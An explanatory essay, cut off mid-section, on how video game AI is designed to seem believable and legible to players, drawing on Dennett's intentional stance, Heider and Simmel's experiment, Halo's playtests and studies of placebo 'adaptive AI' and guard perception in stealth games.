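# What Video Game AI Design Teaches About Legible and Believable Agents

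## What are game designers trying to achieve with AI characters?

A non-player character, or NPC, is a video game character that the program controls instead of a person, such as a guard outside a warehouse or a shopkeeper who sells the player a sword. Game AI is the code that chooses what these characters do. Players tend to talk about NPCs as if they had minds ("the guard heard me", "he thinks I'm behind the crates", "he wants to cut me off"), although the code may be no more than a short set of rules. A large part of the designer's job is to get players to talk about NPCs this way and to play well by thinking of them this way.

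In *What is Game AI?*, Kevin Dill (2013), who worked on the strategy game *Kohan 2*, says that the AI in a game is there to support the particular experience the game is meant to give the player. He prefers the word "experience" to "fun" because some games set out to frighten people or to tell them a story. He separates game AI from what he calls academic AI, which universities teach and which defines an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to maximise its chances of success. Dill thinks maximising success is the wrong target for a game.

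The original *Warcraft*, a 1994 strategy game from Blizzard, shows how much playing to win can differ from giving the player a good experience. In the game's scenarios, the program waited a fixed time and then began creating enemy soldiers just beyond what the player's units could see. It stopped when the player's defences were close to collapse. The enemy didn't need to save money, put up buildings or recruit anyone. Dill confirmed this story with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on Blizzard's strategy games. Giving up on the brink of victory is an absurd way to try to win, but it makes for a very good experience because players of any skill get a desperate battle that they only just survive. Dill adds that the trick works only while the player doesn't know about it.

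### The debt to animation

Dill finds a better model for game AI in film animators, who speak of creating "the illusion of life", a phrase usually traced to Walt Disney. Wile E. Coyote spends most of his screen time hurting his own chances of success, but the cartoon still works. The animator wants the audience to respond to the coyote as a living creature, even though they know he is a drawing.

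Researchers adopted this idea quite directly. The Oz Project, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that studied interactive characters in the 1990s, read the animators' books to learn what its programs had to do. One was *The Illusion of Life*, by the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, which is also cited in Bates's *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994), a paper from the same group. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) lists the resulting requirements. A character needs a personality that affects everything it does, emotions, drives that it pursues whether or not anyone is interacting with it, relationships, and the capacity to change. It also needs some things that the animators' books never mention, such as perception, memory and quick reactions, because a programmer has to build these abilities that a human actor already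 has.

Mateas argues that building AI characters has little in common with ordinary AI research. Researchers put competence first and measure it objectively, by how many problems a program solves, while character builders put personality first and rely on the audience's judgment. AI researchers also look for general solutions, and Mateas questions whether a character like Mickey Mouse is the solution to any general problem.

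### What the code looks like

The most common way to control an NPC is a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A guard, for example, might have patrol, investigate and attack states. He patrols a set route until he hears a noise, then walks to where it came from to investigate. If the player comes into view, he attacks. If he loses sight of the player, he goes back to investigating, and after some seconds of finding nothing he returns to his route. O'Reilly's *Finite State Machines (FSMs)*, an extract from a programming textbook, describes a similar guard who patrols, chases and shoots, and explains that such a character is in exactly one state at any time. The program contains no suspicion, only a state labelled "investigate" and a rule that leads into it. But a player who sees the guard stop, turn his head and walk slowly towards the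 noise will call him suspicious, and that description will let the player correctly predict what he does next.

State machines are easy to write when they are small but get harder as they grow. Noah Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 6.2*, illustrates this with a character who answers a telephone. Picking up, talking and hanging up make a simple machine. But once the author adds caller ID, a second call that interrupts the first, and a check on whether the building is on fire, each addition can break something elsewhere. Three states allow six one-way transitions, ten allow ninety, and thirty allow 870. Dill calls this growth exponential. It is actually quadratic, but that is still a problem when a person has to write and test the rules.

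A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. The designer supplies the goals and actions, and the program works out the order. Jeff Orkin's *Three States and a Plan* (2006) describes the planner he built for the shooter *F.E.A.R.* and contrasts it with a state machine, which prescribes exactly what a character does in every situation.

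Orkin also remarks that all NPCs ever do is move around and play animations, which is true of both kinds of program. A soldier who "takes cover" goes to a certain spot and plays a ducking animation. Since this is all the player sees, designers add signals to explain it. A bark is a short spoken line, such as "Grenade!" or "I'm hit!", that an event triggers to let the player know what an NPC has noticed or decided. Other NPCs don't need barks because, as Dill points out, the program can pass messages between them in code. A telegraph is a visible or audible signal that shows the player what action is coming, such as the ogre raising its club a full second before swinging it down.

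Dill argues that designers deliberately keep game AI simple because they need to control the result. They adjust a character, watch it, and adjust it again, which he says they can do only with code simple enough to understand in full. In 2013, very few games used machine learning for their central AI. One reason he gives is that nobody knows how to write "cool attitude" as a quantity for a program to maximise.

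### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the usual vocabulary for asking whether a player who calls the guard suspicious is making a mistake. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines playing chess against a computer and describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting its next move.

The first is the physical stance, from which one could in principle predict the machine's move by tracing the electrical state of every component and applying the laws of physics. In practice, people use this stance for breakdowns ("nothing will happen, it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, one ignores the wiring and asks what the machine was built to do. Anyone who knows the program can predict the move by following its instructions, provided the machine works as designed.

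By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their own designers to predict in that way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that the predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. Someone playing a chess computer would assume that it wants checkmate and knows where the pieces stand, and so would expect the strongest move they can find.

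In the earlier paper, Dennett declines to say whether the computer really has beliefs. He says, in effect, that calling them information and goal-specifications would not change the prediction. People choose a stance for practical reasons, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. In the later paper, he makes a bolder claim, that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. By his own account, this view had won few converts.

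Attributing beliefs to something is useful only if it yields predictions that we could not otherwise have made, or could have made only with much more effort. Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to raise the worry that the strategy works on anything. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew it would not move, and made up the beliefs to fit. Dennett says anyone is free to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

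Intentional predictions also assume that a system is well designed for its goal, but game designers often have other aims. NPCs therefore make sense as rational agents only as far as someone has designed them to. A *Warcraft* player who reasons that the enemy wants to destroy the town, and so will send one more wave, is wrong when it matters most. Someone who has read the code predicts the enemy's behavior correctly from the design stance.

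### Behaviour that players can read

*Expressive AI* (Mateas, 2003) uses Dennett's idea to define game AI as the part of a game that produces behaviour players understand best by "reading" it as the pursuit of goals given some knowledge. It counts the rest of the game's behaviour as physics. Water may respond beautifully when the player jumps in, and its code may be far more complicated than any guard's, but players can understand the water without attributing goals to it.

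A thing's appearance does not determine whether it counts as game AI or as physics. The enemies in *Space Invaders* look like living creatures, but Mateas counts them as physics because they move mechanically and seem to shoot at random, so a player gains nothing by crediting them with motives. The enemy commander in a strategy game, by contrast, usually never appears on screen, but players sense the commander's presence through what the troops do. For Mateas, game AI requires both a player who interprets behavior this way and code that supports the interpretation, so a child who decides that the invaders are angry does not thereby make them AI.

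Mateas's main example is *Pac-Man*, in which four ghosts chase the player through a maze. If all four simply chased, they would line up behind one another, and three of them would be redundant. If they cooperated perfectly, they would corner the player every time. Toru Iwatani, the game's designer, described his solution in an interview that Mateas quotes. The red ghost heads straight for Pac-Man, while a second aims for a point a few dots in front of his mouth, so the two tend to sandwich him. The others move more at random. Every so often all four scatter before attacking again, because Iwatani thought constant pursuit would discourage players. Mateas thinks the scattering gives the ghosts something like changing moods.

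### Four properties that come apart

People who praise a game's AI may mean that its characters are competent, believable, predictable or legible. A competent character is good at reaching its goal. An audience accepts a believable character as having a life and reasons of its own, however its code works. This sense of "believable" comes from the character arts and has nothing to do with honesty. Mateas's example is Bugs Bunny, who is believable but not at all realistic. A character is predictable if it behaves as an observer who already knows its goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can work out its goal or state from its behaviour early enough to use the knowledge.

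A chess computer, if an opponent counts as a character, is competent but not believable, because it does nothing except play strong moves. The out-of-shape policemen in Orkin's earlier game *No One Lives Forever 2* stop every few seconds during a chase to catch their breath. This makes them worse at catching anybody but more believable, because it gives them a history and a body, which is what the Oz group meant by personality.

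Competence can even make a character less legible. Dill warns against building an AI that thinks too hard, because it will choose actions that make sense only to someone who knows its reasoning. To the player, who doesn't know it, the character seems to behave at random.

*Pac-Man*'s ghosts are believable but only partly legible. Players can tell that the ghosts are chasing Pac-Man, but when Mateas compared three players' descriptions of how each ghost hunts, they agreed on little except the red one. One player wrote that the pink ghost moves at random, and another that it sets ambushes. Mateas considers this disagreement a sign of success because simple rules produced behaviour rich enough to support several interpretations. That seems fair for a maze game, although three descriptions are a small sample. The same ambiguity might be a problem in a game where players need to know which way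 a guard will turn.

The characters in *The Sims*, a game about running a household, are easy to understand but can be unconvincing. Icons over their heads signal what is going on inside them, so the player is seldom in doubt. Yet the graphics researcher Ken Perlin, whom Wardrip-Fruin quotes, found no compelling feeling that they were real. If the player tells a mother who is feeding her baby to play with it, she puts the baby down, steps away, walks back to the bassinet and picks the baby up again. The player can follow each step, but a real mother wouldn't behave this way. Mateas, however, cites the same characters, who change their habits when a new object arrives in the house, as an example of apparent life.

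The invaders in *Space Invaders* are predictable without being believable. Once a newcomer knows that they move down to the bottom of the screen, nothing about their march is surprising. Some designers want predictability. Dill describes *World of Warcraft* as heavily scripted and highly predictable by choice, and sees nothing wrong with that.

Predictability and legibility are the two properties people most often confuse. When a guard walks in a straight line towards one of two neighbouring doors, his path is predictable if you already know which door he wants. It isn't very legible, because if you don't know, you can hardly tell until he arrives. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave the two properties separate mathematical definitions and confirmed in experiments that they can conflict.

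Mateas could not say which *Pac-Man* players understood the ghosts correctly, because he could find no detailed account of the code. The game's programmers could have told him. Games are useful for thinking about minds and the appearance of minds because designers can look up the rules they wrote and compare them with what players believe is going on. They learn what players believe in playtests, where they watch people play an unfinished game and question them. The comparison shows where players can predict what the code will do by assuming that a character sees, wants and plans, and where that assumption makes them predict wrongly. People now say "believes" and "wants" of AI systems too, but nobody has a short list of those systems' rules to check such descriptions against.

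## Why do players see a mind in a few simple rules?

Players talk about what a character wants even when the character on screen is very simple. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) found that college students talked the same way about a few pieces of cardboard. The students watched a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around at various speeds. The only other thing on screen is a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door.

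In the film, the two triangles knock against each other while the disc moves into the rectangle. The large triangle then goes in and moves suddenly towards the disc, which darts from corner to corner. The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the door closes with the large triangle still inside. When the large triangle gets out, it follows the other two around the rectangle twice. They leave the screen, and it hits the rectangle's walls until the walls break. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

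They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle, but she too was calling the triangle "he" by the end.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, so their doing so proves nothing, but the agreement among their answers is better evidence. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three said the disc went into the house for protection or because the fight frightened it. Half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman, although one student saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

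Heider and Simmel traced these readings to particular features of the movement. Viewers see one triangle hit the other because the first moves in fast and stops on contact, just as the second starts moving in the same direction. They say that the shapes push the door, never the reverse, because the shapes move by themselves elsewhere in the film and the door doesn't. Often the movement alone doesn't determine what viewers see. When a dog runs behind a rabbit through long grass, we see a chase, but when a small rabbit runs behind a big one, we see the big one leading. The motives viewers see also depend on the surroundings. The disc only crosses a line, but viewers say it is hiding because a fight is going on next to it.

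A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. The questions again invited them to see people, and all but two did, but they no longer agreed on what was happening. One wrote about a man struggling against Fate, another about a prisoner escaping his executioner, and a third about parents quarrelling over a child. Heider and Simmel had composed the forward film scene by scene, and viewers largely recognized the fight and the chase they had put into it, but nobody had composed the backward version. People seem to see agents in moving shapes with very little help, but they agree about the agents' motives only when someone has arranged the timing and order of events to suggest one interpretation.

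Heider and Simmel deliberately did not consider whether the students' interpretations of the triangle were correct. The students also did not have to predict what it would do next, so a wrong interpretation had no consequences for them. A player who decides that an enemy is frightened, however, will act on that idea and soon find out whether it helped.

### Simple rules in the right setting

In *Trigens Can't Swim*, Pinchbeck (2008) applies Dennett's intentional stance to first-person shooters. He argues that whether a non-player character seems intelligent depends as much on cues that invite players to take this stance as on the character's code. Even complex code won't make a character seem clever if players can't see its effects.

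His simplest case comes from *Doom* (1993), in which the player fights zombies and fireball-throwing demons called imps. If a zombie accidentally shoots an imp, the imp throws a fireball back at it. The rule is very crude, but Pinchbeck says it is easy to see an imp in pain lashing out in rage, because the reaction is so familiar. Players who have caught on try to get one kind of monster standing in front of another, so that the monsters fight and reduce their own numbers. A player who thinks of the imp as angry can work out whom it will attack next without seeing the code, whereas Dennett worried that the beliefs we gave the lectern told us nothing new. But the rule gives no reason to expect anything else that usually goes with anger, such as the imp complaining to other imps about the zombie.

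Pinchbeck also writes a small rule of his own to show how little code the effect needs. When an agent loses ten or more points of health, the rule makes it move faster and react more quickly, raises its chance of shooting by 20, and lowers its accuracy by 20. A player would see a wounded soldier rushing about and firing wildly. Pinchbeck thinks it would be natural to call this rage or panic, though the rule contains no variable for either.

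He did not take this rule from a published game or test it on players, so it is only a sketch of how the effect could work. The choice between "rage" and "panic" also matters more than he allows. We'd expect an enraged soldier to charge and a panicking one to run away, but the rule changes only the soldier's speed, not his direction, so two players could both find the soldier convincing and make opposite predictions about where he will go.

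In *Far Cry* (2004), the story helps players interpret how the monsters called Trigens behave. Players learn before meeting them that Trigens are genetically engineered apes. Trigens drown even in fairly shallow water and normally avoid it. Pinchbeck says the simplest interpretation is that they are afraid of water, which seems natural to players because hardly anyone has seen a gorilla swim. Players who assume this fear can correctly predict that a Trigen will stay on land. But a Trigen will also leap at a player who has water behind him, and if the player ducks in time, it lands in the water and drowns. A frightened animal would presumably be more careful.

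Players can also accept simple code when the behavior it produces suits the character. The mercenaries can use an alarm to call reinforcements, while a Trigen treats the alarm's pole as an obstacle. This doesn't bother players, who would be more surprised to see an ape raise the alarm. The demons and zombies in *Doom 3* (2004) hardly use their surroundings. Pinchbeck calls them "profoundly stupid", but says this suits the living dead.

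Sometimes the setting makes a programming shortcut look like knowledge. In *Resistance: Fall of Man* (2006), enemies called Steelheads carry a rifle that shoots through walls. This simplifies the programming, because a Steelhead can turn towards the player without checking what is in between. To the player, the Steelheads seem to know where he is hiding and to be trying to flush him out. A sound recording can also suggest personality. A player who watches *Far Cry*'s mercenaries through binoculars may overhear two of them grumbling about the heat and the insects. The game has only played an audio file, but the two now seem to have opinions and to have known each other for some time.

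Pinchbeck's evidence is his own close description of the games; he did not survey players. He quotes an estimate that fewer than a third of *Halo*'s players worked out why the small aliens called Grunts ran away, even though the designers had exaggerated the reason as much as they could. This should make designers cautious about simple cues, since a cue can lead players to take the intentional stance only if they notice it.

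### Why tough enemies look clever

The designers who made that estimate had watched many people play. Bungie, the studio behind the shooter *Halo* (2001), would bring in 25 to 35 people who weren't serious gamers and had never played the game, let them play for an hour, and then survey them. The designers described this method in the speaker notes to a 2002 talk, which are online as *They're Random, Baby!*. They watched the sessions in person because they thought it was the fastest way to make themselves face reality. During one early playtest, more than half of the players asked if they could stop and go home.

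*The Illusion of Intelligence*, Butcher and Griesemer's slides for the same talk, gives the survey results from two playtests, one with weak enemies and one with tough ones.

| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

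When the enemies were weak, a fifth of the players said they were not intelligent. When the enemies were tough, nobody said this, and the share of players who called them very intelligent was about five times as high. Butcher and Griesemer summarize this as "Smarter = Tougher" and "Tougher = Smarter", and say that players assume easy enemies are dumb.

These percentages represent very few people. Butcher and Griesemer do not give the number of players in either test, but every figure for the weak enemies is a multiple of four, which would fit a group of 25. In that case, two players called the weak enemies very intelligent and five called them not intelligent. If the other group was Bungie's usual size, the 43% who called the tough enemies very intelligent were 11 to 15 people. Even in groups this small, a difference of around ten people is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

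The cause of the difference is less clear. The slides list no other changes between the two versions of the game, but a studio in the middle of development might also have changed the levels, weapons or animations. Slightly fewer people found the game too hard when the enemies were tough, which is odd if toughness was the only change. That gap may amount to only three people in one group and two in the other. The second version may also have been better in other ways, and players who were enjoying it more may have been more generous about the AI.

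The word "Lifespan" appears next to the figures on the slide, which suggests one way that toughness could affect the answers. *Halo*'s enemies have code for taking cover, retreating and throwing grenades. If an enemy dies almost as soon as the player sees it, the player sees none of this behavior, whereas a tougher enemy lives long enough to show several of these actions. The second group may therefore have been judging the same code after seeing more of it, which would make their opinion better informed. The survey can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that people call anything that gives them trouble clever.

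The layout of a level can also change how intelligent the same decision code seems. According to the designers' notes in *They're Random, Baby!*, a fight in a corridor gives enemies nothing intelligent to do. If the rooms connect, enemies can attack the player from the side, which makes them seem more intelligent. The player can also try going around them and see how they react.

Bungie's designers also assumed that players expect an enemy to have abilities much like their own, as they explain elsewhere in *They're Random, Baby!*. That expectation can lead a player to see planning where there is none. Isegoria's blog post *The AI’s Too Good* describes a computer opponent in a pool game that could sink a ball from any position. It never calculated where the white ball would end up, and quite often it pocketed that ball too. People still complained that the AI was too good. The story is only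 an anecdote, but the players' reasoning is easy to follow. A human who sinks ball after ball must be planning each shot to set up the next, so they assumed the computer was doing the same.

The same thing happened with a puzzle game in which players and the computer take turns swapping coloured tiles to make matches. Players suspected the computer of cheating when it was only lucky. A developer at Demiurge Studios (2015) checked the code and found that the computer chose swaps using two very simple rules, didn't look ahead, and picked at random between equally good swaps. The code that chose its moves had no connection to the new tiles, which the game picked at random, with a chance of about 15% for each colour and about 11% for a special tile.

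### What players believe before they start

Denisova and Cairns, in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), tested whether people would see intelligence simply because someone had told them to expect it. Twenty-one students played two 20-minute rounds of *Don't Starve*, a survival game in which the player gathers objects, builds tools and tries to stay alive on a randomly generated map. The researchers told them that one round had "adaptive AI", which would adjust the game world to their skill, and that the other did not. Neither round had adaptive AI, and the only difference between them was the map. The order of the labels varied from player to player.

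After each round, the students filled in a questionnaire about immersion, or how absorbed they had been in the game. Scores, which can range from 31 to 155, averaged 119.86 for the round with the imaginary AI and 111.90 for the other (p = 0.011). If the label made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in ninety such experiments.

The players also described what the AI had done. One felt it "put me into a safer environment" and supplied things when they were needed. Another thought it was scattering useful objects to stop players from finding too many at once. A third had seen one spider approach the campfire on the first night and run away, and then three spiders charge on the second night. This player concluded that not chasing the first spider had caused the change in tactic. Eleven of the 21 players said the adaptive round was harder than the other,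 and ten said it was easier. Because the maps were random, some players had easy rounds and others had hard ones, and players could explain either result by assuming the AI was adapting to them.

Denisova and Cairns report that by the end every participant was convinced that an AI had been adapting to them. This is slightly at odds with their questionnaire, in which five people answered that the game had not really adapted. Two participants, both of whom had studied AI, also said they had been sceptical that such a feature was plausible. The five players who had not heard of adaptive AI before showed a bigger difference between rounds than the 16 who had, but five people are too few to show whether knowing about adaptive AI makes players much less susceptible to the effect.

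The first experiment had another problem. Anyone who plays two rounds with different labels will look for a difference, and may report one to please the researcher. So Denisova and Cairns ran a second study in which 40 new people each played one 20-minute round. Half heard about the adaptive AI and half did not. Average immersion was 124.15 among those who heard about it and 116.00 among the rest (p = 0.019), a gap almost the same size as before.

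A person can be immersed in a jigsaw puzzle without seeing a mind in it, so the second study's other ratings are more useful here. On a scale from 1 to 5, players rated how far they agreed that the game changed its behaviour when they were doing too well or too badly. Those who had heard about the AI averaged 3.20, against 1.90 for those who had not. Players had only one round to go on, so their descriptions were vaguer than in the first study, and one pointed out that a random environment makes it hard to tell whether anything has changed. Others still attributed a purpose to the AI. One decided that it sent enemies to attack because the player had been avoiding fights and it wanted that part of the game to be used.

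These players could hardly have noticed the deception, because they had no real adaptation to compare with the false one. In *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2019) therefore separately varied what players were told and whether the game adapted. In their first experiment, 120 people played a short shooting game against zombie toys with a 90-second timer. The timer ran normally for half of them, and for the other half it imperceptibly sped up or slowed down depending on how well they were doing. In each half, a third of the players were told nothing about adaptation, a third were told that the timer adapted but not how, and a third got a full explanation.

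The real adaptation increased immersion (p < 0.001). Telling players that the game adapted also increased it (p = 0.008), by about the same amount whether or not this was true. But when Denisova and Cairns compared the groups in pairs, only players given the full explanation differed reliably from those told nothing (p = 0.015). For the vaguer message, which is closer to the one in the *Don't Starve* studies, the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.093). A second experiment with 60 players used a different game, a more conventional kind of adaptation and longer sessions. Players who had heard about the adaptation were again more immersed, whether or not the game had it.

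The information also changed how people played. Those who had heard only that the timer adapted scored about 408 points on average, compared with 336 for those who had heard nothing. Some players said they had tried to use the feature to gain extra time. A false belief about the code can therefore change how people play as well as how they describe the game afterwards. This makes the mistake harder to notice, because someone who plays better after hearing about a helpful AI seems to have good evidence that it is helping.

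People can also do the reverse and explain a real mind as a program. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), researchers showed people a match between two professional players of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game, but hid the names and said that an AI with some flaws controlled one side. The viewers generally believed it. One explained the player's habit of repeating an action over and over by saying that "he must have been programmed to spam". When the player's behaviour looked human, another viewer suggested that the AI was trying to act like a human. Both comments treat the player as a program, but the second also gives the supposed program an aim. Calling something an AI evidently doesn't stop people from using the intentional stance on it, but it does change how they explain where the behaviour comes from.

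Telling players whether their opponent is a human or a computer also affects how much they enjoy the game. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined nine experiments that compared human and computer opponents in competitive games. People enjoyed playing against a computer less, by a little under two-thirds of a standard deviation (g = 0.631). In six of the experiments, the researchers disguised who was controlling the opponent, so differences in its behaviour are unlikely to explain those results. The other three compared actual human and computer opponents, so differences in how they played may explain some of the combined gap. Even a computer opponent that played exactly like a person could therefore disappoint players who were told what it was.

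### Better code that players don't notice

People are not very good at telling programs from humans without a label. In *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021), people watched matches from a fighting game and guessed which fighters were human. They were wrong more often than they were right. Three experienced players then looked at five clips with two fighters in each. They identified eight, six and two of the ten fighters correctly, a total of 16 out of 30, which is about what they would have got by chance. The most successful of the three took smooth, "nice" movement as a sign of AI, a simple cue that a programmer could easily remove.

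Wetzel and Anderson's *What You See Is Not What You Get* (2017) more directly compares what players perceive with what the code does. Players faced two dozen AI opponents in a turn-based strategy game, ranked them by difficulty, realism and fun, and explained what they believed each one's strategy was.

Opponents that used complex techniques often achieved higher scores, but players found them no more difficult, realistic or fun than much simpler ones. The opponent that players considered the most realistic used a Monte Carlo method, which typically chooses a move by simulating many random continuations of the game and seeing which moves tend to turn out well. Wetzel and Anderson thought it was arguably the least human-like AI in the test. Players may not have taken "realistic" to mean exactly "like a person", but if they meant something close to that, the program that seemed most human to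 them made its decisions in a very unhuman way.

In *Halo*, by contrast, tougher enemies did seem more intelligent. The two results may be compatible if what matters is toughness that players can feel. Players of a shooter know within seconds that an enemy is hard to kill, whereas an opponent in a strategy game may finish with a higher score without doing anything players find hard to deal with. Better opponents didn't reliably make the game more enjoyable either, as Wetzel and Anderson found no factor that correlated highly with how much people enjoyed playing against a particular AI.

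Players can miss the effect of an AI even when it changes their own behaviour. *Evaluating the Effects of AI Directors for Quest Selection* (2024) tested AI directors, which are programs that choose what a game will offer the player next. In this study they chose quests, the tasks a game sets. Some directors tailored their choices to the player and others didn't. People played measurably differently depending on which kind they had, but most of their survey answers showed no sign that they had noticed, and some said the two experiences felt the same. By contrast, Denisova and Cairns's players described in some detail an AI that wasn't there, because someone had told them about it.

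## How do games show what a character has noticed and what it will do next?

Players easily miss what an AI is doing, so designers who want players to respond to its behavior have to show it. The most direct way is to use an honest signal, which shows a state or decision that exists in the program.

*Halo*'s designers believed that even the smartest AI is useless if players can't tell what it is thinking. They were especially wary of hidden state, which is anything in the code that changes what a character does but that the player can't perceive. Suppose an alien has a morale score that drops whenever a friend dies, and the alien runs away when the score reaches zero. If nothing on screen shows morale falling, the alien seems to run at random, and the player learns nothing that will help in the next fight.

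*Halo*'s characters show their state through language, posture and gesture. The aliens' speech is partly English played backwards, so players can't understand the words but can hear the mood. A character that is sneaking holds its body differently from one that is running or hiding. Particular events also trigger short animations, such as a dive or a roll. The designers kept the characters' decisions to simple cause and effect, and gave each decision its own animation and dialogue. Where an animation couldn't convey what a character had decided, they still wanted players to see that it had decided something.

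A character's gaze also shows what it has noticed. The code tracks which objects interest each character and uses this to control where the character faces, aims and looks. Characters turn towards a newcomer, watch a friend walk past, look at dead bodies and spin round when the player starts shooting. The designers found that this produced a lot of lifelike behaviour with very few resources.

*Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes the records behind this kind of behaviour in the sequel. For each possible target, a character stores details such as where it last saw the target and which way the target was facing. The program updates the record only with what the character could perceive, so the record goes out of date if the player slips behind a wall and moves on. The character still bases most of its decisions on this record, and may walk round to get a clear shot at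 a place the player has already left. Isla says such a character can believe things that are not true, and "believe" here refers to a particular piece of stored data. The records cover only potential targets, such as soldiers and vehicles, so a *Halo 2* character has no beliefs of this kind about a lift or a weapon on the floor.

Bungie mostly gave enemies abilities like the player's, because that is what players expect. The shields of the Elites, tall alien warriors, recharge exactly as the player's do. No enemy has perfect aim. Some can turn invisible, but the player gets to try invisibility too. The designers allowed exceptions as long as players could recognise the ability and easily predict its limits. The Flood, for example, run faster than the player.

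Butcher and Griesemer also list "racial personalities" among the designers' responsibilities. In practice, this meant giving each species one dominant trait. The small Grunts are cowards who hide when someone aims at them. Elites are aggressive, so they rarely hide unless the player does, and they charge when badly hurt. A caricature is easier to write than a complex portrait, and it helps players remember what they have seen and make sense of what they haven't. The angry imp in *Doom* had only one rule behind its anger, so knowing it was angry helped players predict only one thing. Knowing that a Grunt is cowardly helps them predict more, because the designers wrote many rules to fit that trait. Isla says Grunts have an inordinate number of triggers for retreating.

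In Prima Games' *An interview with Damian Isla of Bungie*, Isla says the team designed much of this behaviour around what would "read to the player". He calls this goal transparency, meaning that an untrained observer should be able to guess a character's internal state and explain and predict its actions.

### The Grunts and their dead leader

Players can miss even very obvious signals. In *Halo*, Grunts run away when an Elite is killed, but at first none of the playtesters noticed. The designers kept adding clues until, in the released game, every Grunt fled in exaggerated panic every time an Elite died, waving its hands above its head and screaming. Half the time, one of them also shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The designers still estimated that fewer than a third of players made the connection.

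They concluded from their playtests that anything not totally obvious is too subtle, and that half of players will miss even the most obvious signal the first three times it appears.

Two-thirds of players probably saw the Grunts screaming but missed the reason for it. Seeing that the Grunts are frightened lets a player chase them, but knowing why lets the player start the next fight by shooting the Elite, which gets rid of several enemies at once. The panic run shows the fear very well, but apart from the shouted line, only the timing points to the cause, and at that moment the player has just been busy with an Elite.

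*Halo 2* has a rule called "flee_because_leader_died". When a character dies, the game notifies the others. If the dead character was a leader, the game adds the rule to a Grunt's list of possible actions for a second or two. It then checks further conditions, such as whether another leader is nearby, and the Grunt flees only if nothing with higher priority is already happening. A player who says "they're running because their leader is dead" is nearly repeating the rule's name. But each extra condition that makes the behaviour more sensible also adds an exception for players to learn, and many players had missed the behaviour even when it had no exceptions.

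### How much warning an attack gives

A player has to notice a telegraphed attack in time, as well as understand it. Suppose an enemy raises its sword and the blow lands 500 milliseconds later. If the player needs about 250 milliseconds to see the movement and press a button, and the dodge takes another 100 to move the character out of the way, that leaves 150 milliseconds. The player can lose that time by hesitating or looking at another enemy.

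If the wind-up lasts only 300 milliseconds, the same sum comes to minus 50. A player who waits for the signal gets hit even after reacting perfectly. To survive, the player must guess, or memorise when the attack comes and press the button early. The raised sword then gives little warning, though it does help the player understand afterwards what happened. Dill's ogre holds its club up for a full second, which leaves 650 milliseconds, enough for most people to choose between blocking and stepping aside.

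An attack animation gives useful warning only once the player can tell which attack is coming. Suppose an enemy has an overhead blow that the player must sidestep and a sweep that the player must jump over, and both animations look the same for the first 200 milliseconds. A 500-millisecond wind-up then gives only 300 milliseconds of useful warning, and the player has to guess. Making the two animations differ from the first frame will help, whereas making them longer might not.

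A character also has to follow through on an attack it has telegraphed. If the ogre could raise its club, see the player dodge and change its mind, it would fight better, but players could no longer rely on the raised club to predict its attack.

### How a guard notices an intruder

In a stealth game, the player sneaks past guards and needs to know what they can perceive. Rabin's *Vision Zones and Object Identification Certainty* describes the simple method that many games use. The program checks whether the player is close enough, whether the player is within the guard's field of view, and whether a straight line from the guard reaches the player without hitting a wall. If all three are true, the guard sees the player. Because the result is only yes or no, the player gets no warning before being seen.

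*Thief* (1998), one of the first big stealth games, had trouble showing players what its guards had noticed. After a year and a half of work, players could sometimes walk right past a guard, while at other times a guard spotted them at once in what seemed a good hiding place. Paul Neurath, the studio's founder, recalls in Game Developer that players didn't know what the guard was thinking or how well they were hiding. The team solved this with a gem at the bottom of the screen that grows brighter or dimmer with the player's visibility. The gem shows one of the facts that the guards' code depends on and nothing about the guards themselves, but this was enough for players to work out much of the rest.

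*Splinter Cell: Blacklist* (2013), in which the player is a spy called Sam Fisher, has a more elaborate system. Game Developer also published an account of it, based on a talk and a book chapter by Martin Walsh, the game's lead AI developer. Each guard has several zones of vision because a single cone models eyesight poorly. People can see almost 180 degrees, but only the middle is sharp. The main zone is shaped like a coffin, so a guard sees clearly ahead but not far off to the sides. GMTK, a video series on game design, describes a wider box for peripheral vision and a small area behind the guard for sensing someone close behind.

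If Fisher is inside a zone, the program draws lines from the guard's eyes to eight bones in his body and counts how many are clear. The number needed for the guard to detect him depends on his pose, so crouching behind a crate is safer than standing in the open.

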